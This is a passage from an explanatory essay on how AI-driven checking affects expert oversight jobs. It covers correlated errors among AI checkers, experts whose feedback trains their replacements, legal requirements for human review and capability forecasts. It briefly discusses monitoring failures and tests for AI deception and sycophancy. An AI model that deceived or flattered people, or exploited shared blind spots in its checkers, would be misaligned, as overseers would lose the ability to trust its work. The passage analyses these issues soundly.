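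A second AI system can check the first checker, and a third can check the second, but they may all share the same fault. The chain needs to end in something other than a model's opinion, such as a formal proof, a real-world result or a set of cases that people have judged carefully. Hossain and colleagues recommend the set of cases. The set needn't be large. With 300 known faults, the company in the example would expect about 14 joint misses at the measured correlation, compared with two if its reviewers' errors were unrelated. The people who prepare the cases must be highly skilled, because the company will use their answers to judge all its checkers.

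### Experts who train their replacements

Experts may automate their own work by doing it well. Suppose the payments engineer rejects a change and explains that the code must create the refund label once, before the first attempt. Her comment and the corrected code show an AI reviewer exactly what to look for. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this the "codifier's curse". In their model, the stock of knowledge that AI can use grows in two ways, through deliberate research and through a second term,

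β × T

where T is the time experts spend on work such as checking and β is the share of their know-how that digital systems manage to record.

Experts can't protect themselves by keeping quiet if others will share the same knowledge. Suppose an AI company offers the engineer $20,000 to label faulty code, and the resulting system will cut her pay by $5,000 a year for ten years. She would lose $30,000 overall, so she should refuse if her refusal would prevent the system. But if a hundred other engineers know the same things, one of them will accept, and she will lose the $50,000 in pay whether or not she takes the $20,000, so she accepts too.

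The economists don't estimate β, and it probably varies a lot. It is easy to record a written review comment, but much harder to record why an engineer felt uneasy about a change and looked twice. New kinds of faults also keep appearing as companies adopt new software, so experts would become redundant only if AI learned to find them faster than they appeared.

The recorded judgements may also be poor. Developers trained many current models on human feedback. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a loop in which tired or careless overseers approve bad work and future systems learn from those approvals. An engineer who approves forty requests a day with little checking produces plenty of data, but an AI system trained on it would mostly learn what a tired engineer will accept.

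Something like the codifier's curse has already happened in safety research. Chen and colleagues could automate the search for fixes only because other researchers had spent years turning vague worries about deception and sycophancy into scored tests. That is good for society, and those researchers may be glad to move on to problems nobody can measure yet. But a caseworker whose reviews train a fraud detector may have no comparable work to move on to.

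### Will the law always require a person?

Some economists assume that part of the checking will always stay human. Gan makes this an explicit assumption, on the grounds that certification, liability and responsibility for a judgement can't be fully delegated. In his model, the human labour needed for each unit of output is

e × s + (1 − e) × r

where e is the share of the job that is execution, s is the human labour each execution task still takes, and r is the share of checking that stays human however capable AI becomes.

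If a job is 60% execution and r is 0.5, having AI take over all the execution cuts the labour needed from 0.8 to 0.2, a drop of 75%. If r is 0.1, the labour needed falls from 0.64 to 0.04, a drop of 94%. The number of people still needed depends almost entirely on r, which Gan doesn't estimate. Catalini, Hui and Wu instead treat the human share as shrinking as more of the work becomes measurable.

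The EU's AI Act gives Gan's assumption some support, since its duty to appoint human overseers applies however good the software is. But the Act doesn't say how much checking they must do. Suppose a bank makes a million automated credit decisions a year. If a person had to spend five minutes on each, the bank would need about 46 full-time staff. If two people monitored the system and examined a sample, the bank might still satisfy the law.

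Elsewhere, regulators have already let machines make decisions that used to need a professional. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. Its maker accepted liability for the system's diagnoses and took out malpractice insurance. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, and remote staff can help when a car gets stuck. Both services still involve people, but fewer of them, and they no longer review each decision.

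These cases also show that a company can be held liable for mistakes, and pay for them, without employing anyone to look for them. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect companies to compete by insuring the results of their AI systems, and think that whoever provides the insurance will need expert checkers to keep losses down. That seems right as long as experts find errors that automated checkers miss. If an insurer found from its records that human review didn't reduce losses, it would have no reason to pay for that review, and might charge more if reviewers often overrode correct answers.

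Laws can also change, as the amendments to the AI Act show. Lawmakers may want to keep a human decision-maker even where a machine would make fewer mistakes, since many people would object to a machine sending someone to prison. Some human role will probably survive for a long time in courts, welfare offices and medicine. It is much less certain that this role will employ many people or keep them skilled.

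### Fast and slow forecasts

Developers expect AI's abilities to grow quickly. METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR put this length at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, and it has been doubling roughly every four months. If that pace continued, the length would reach a working month by about the middle of 2027. At the slower pace METR found for 2019 to 2025, a doubling every seven months, it would reach a working month early in 2028.

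OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and describes it as working under human supervision. Fortune (2026) says such a system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. Both descriptions could be true if people supervised the system less closely, but they would then have to judge larger and less familiar pieces of work.

Outside experts expect a longer wait for artificial general intelligence. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which the median expert expected it in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Under the institute's demanding definition, AI would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating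 progress on benchmarks.

The two forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest, because AI could complete half of all month-long programming tasks in 2028 and still be worse than a good lawyer or caseworker at part of their job in 2045. A 50% success rate would also require a lot of checking, since someone has to find out which tasks failed.

How many overseers each forecast implies depends heavily on whether automated checkers become reliable, so the table divides the fast forecast in two.

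| Forecast | Workplace overseers | Specialist overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, reliable checkers | Few, mostly setting limits, auditing samples and handling appeals | Few, mostly building tests and reference cases |
| Fast progress, checkers that share the AI's errors | Many, with deep knowledge of their field, though some work is beyond them | Many more investigators, and people able to justify refusing a release |
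| Slow progress | Many, reviewing work much like today's | Steady growth, with time to train newcomers |

If AI progresses quickly and AI checkers are reliable, training large numbers of human reviewers now would be mostly wasted effort. An engineer who starts work in 2026 and needs ten years to become a senior reviewer would qualify in 2036, long after AI had taken over the job. A company would benefit more from a few people who could tell when its AI checkers had stopped working.

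If AI progresses quickly and AI checkers remain unreliable, even a large and well-trained workforce could fall behind. Overseers could insist on smaller tasks, or on answers in a form that people or simple programs can verify, such as a mathematical proof. Otherwise they would have to decide whether to use work that they can't judge, which requires authority and a willingness to refuse more than skill at finding errors.

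The skill forecasts best fit a future in which AI progresses slowly. Employers would then need people who know their subject well enough to correct AI's work, and juniors hired today would have long careers doing it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall in AI progress unlikely because it has seen no sign of one. Anthropic has a stake in that view because it sells AI, but the measured trends are consistent with it for now.

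The experiments so far suggest an outcome between the first two rows. Automated checkers already do well on problems that people know how to measure, but the best ones share enough errors that their agreement can be misleading. Progress could also be uneven. A software company might soon need few reviewers, while a benefits office, which may never learn whether a claim was true, might need as many as before.
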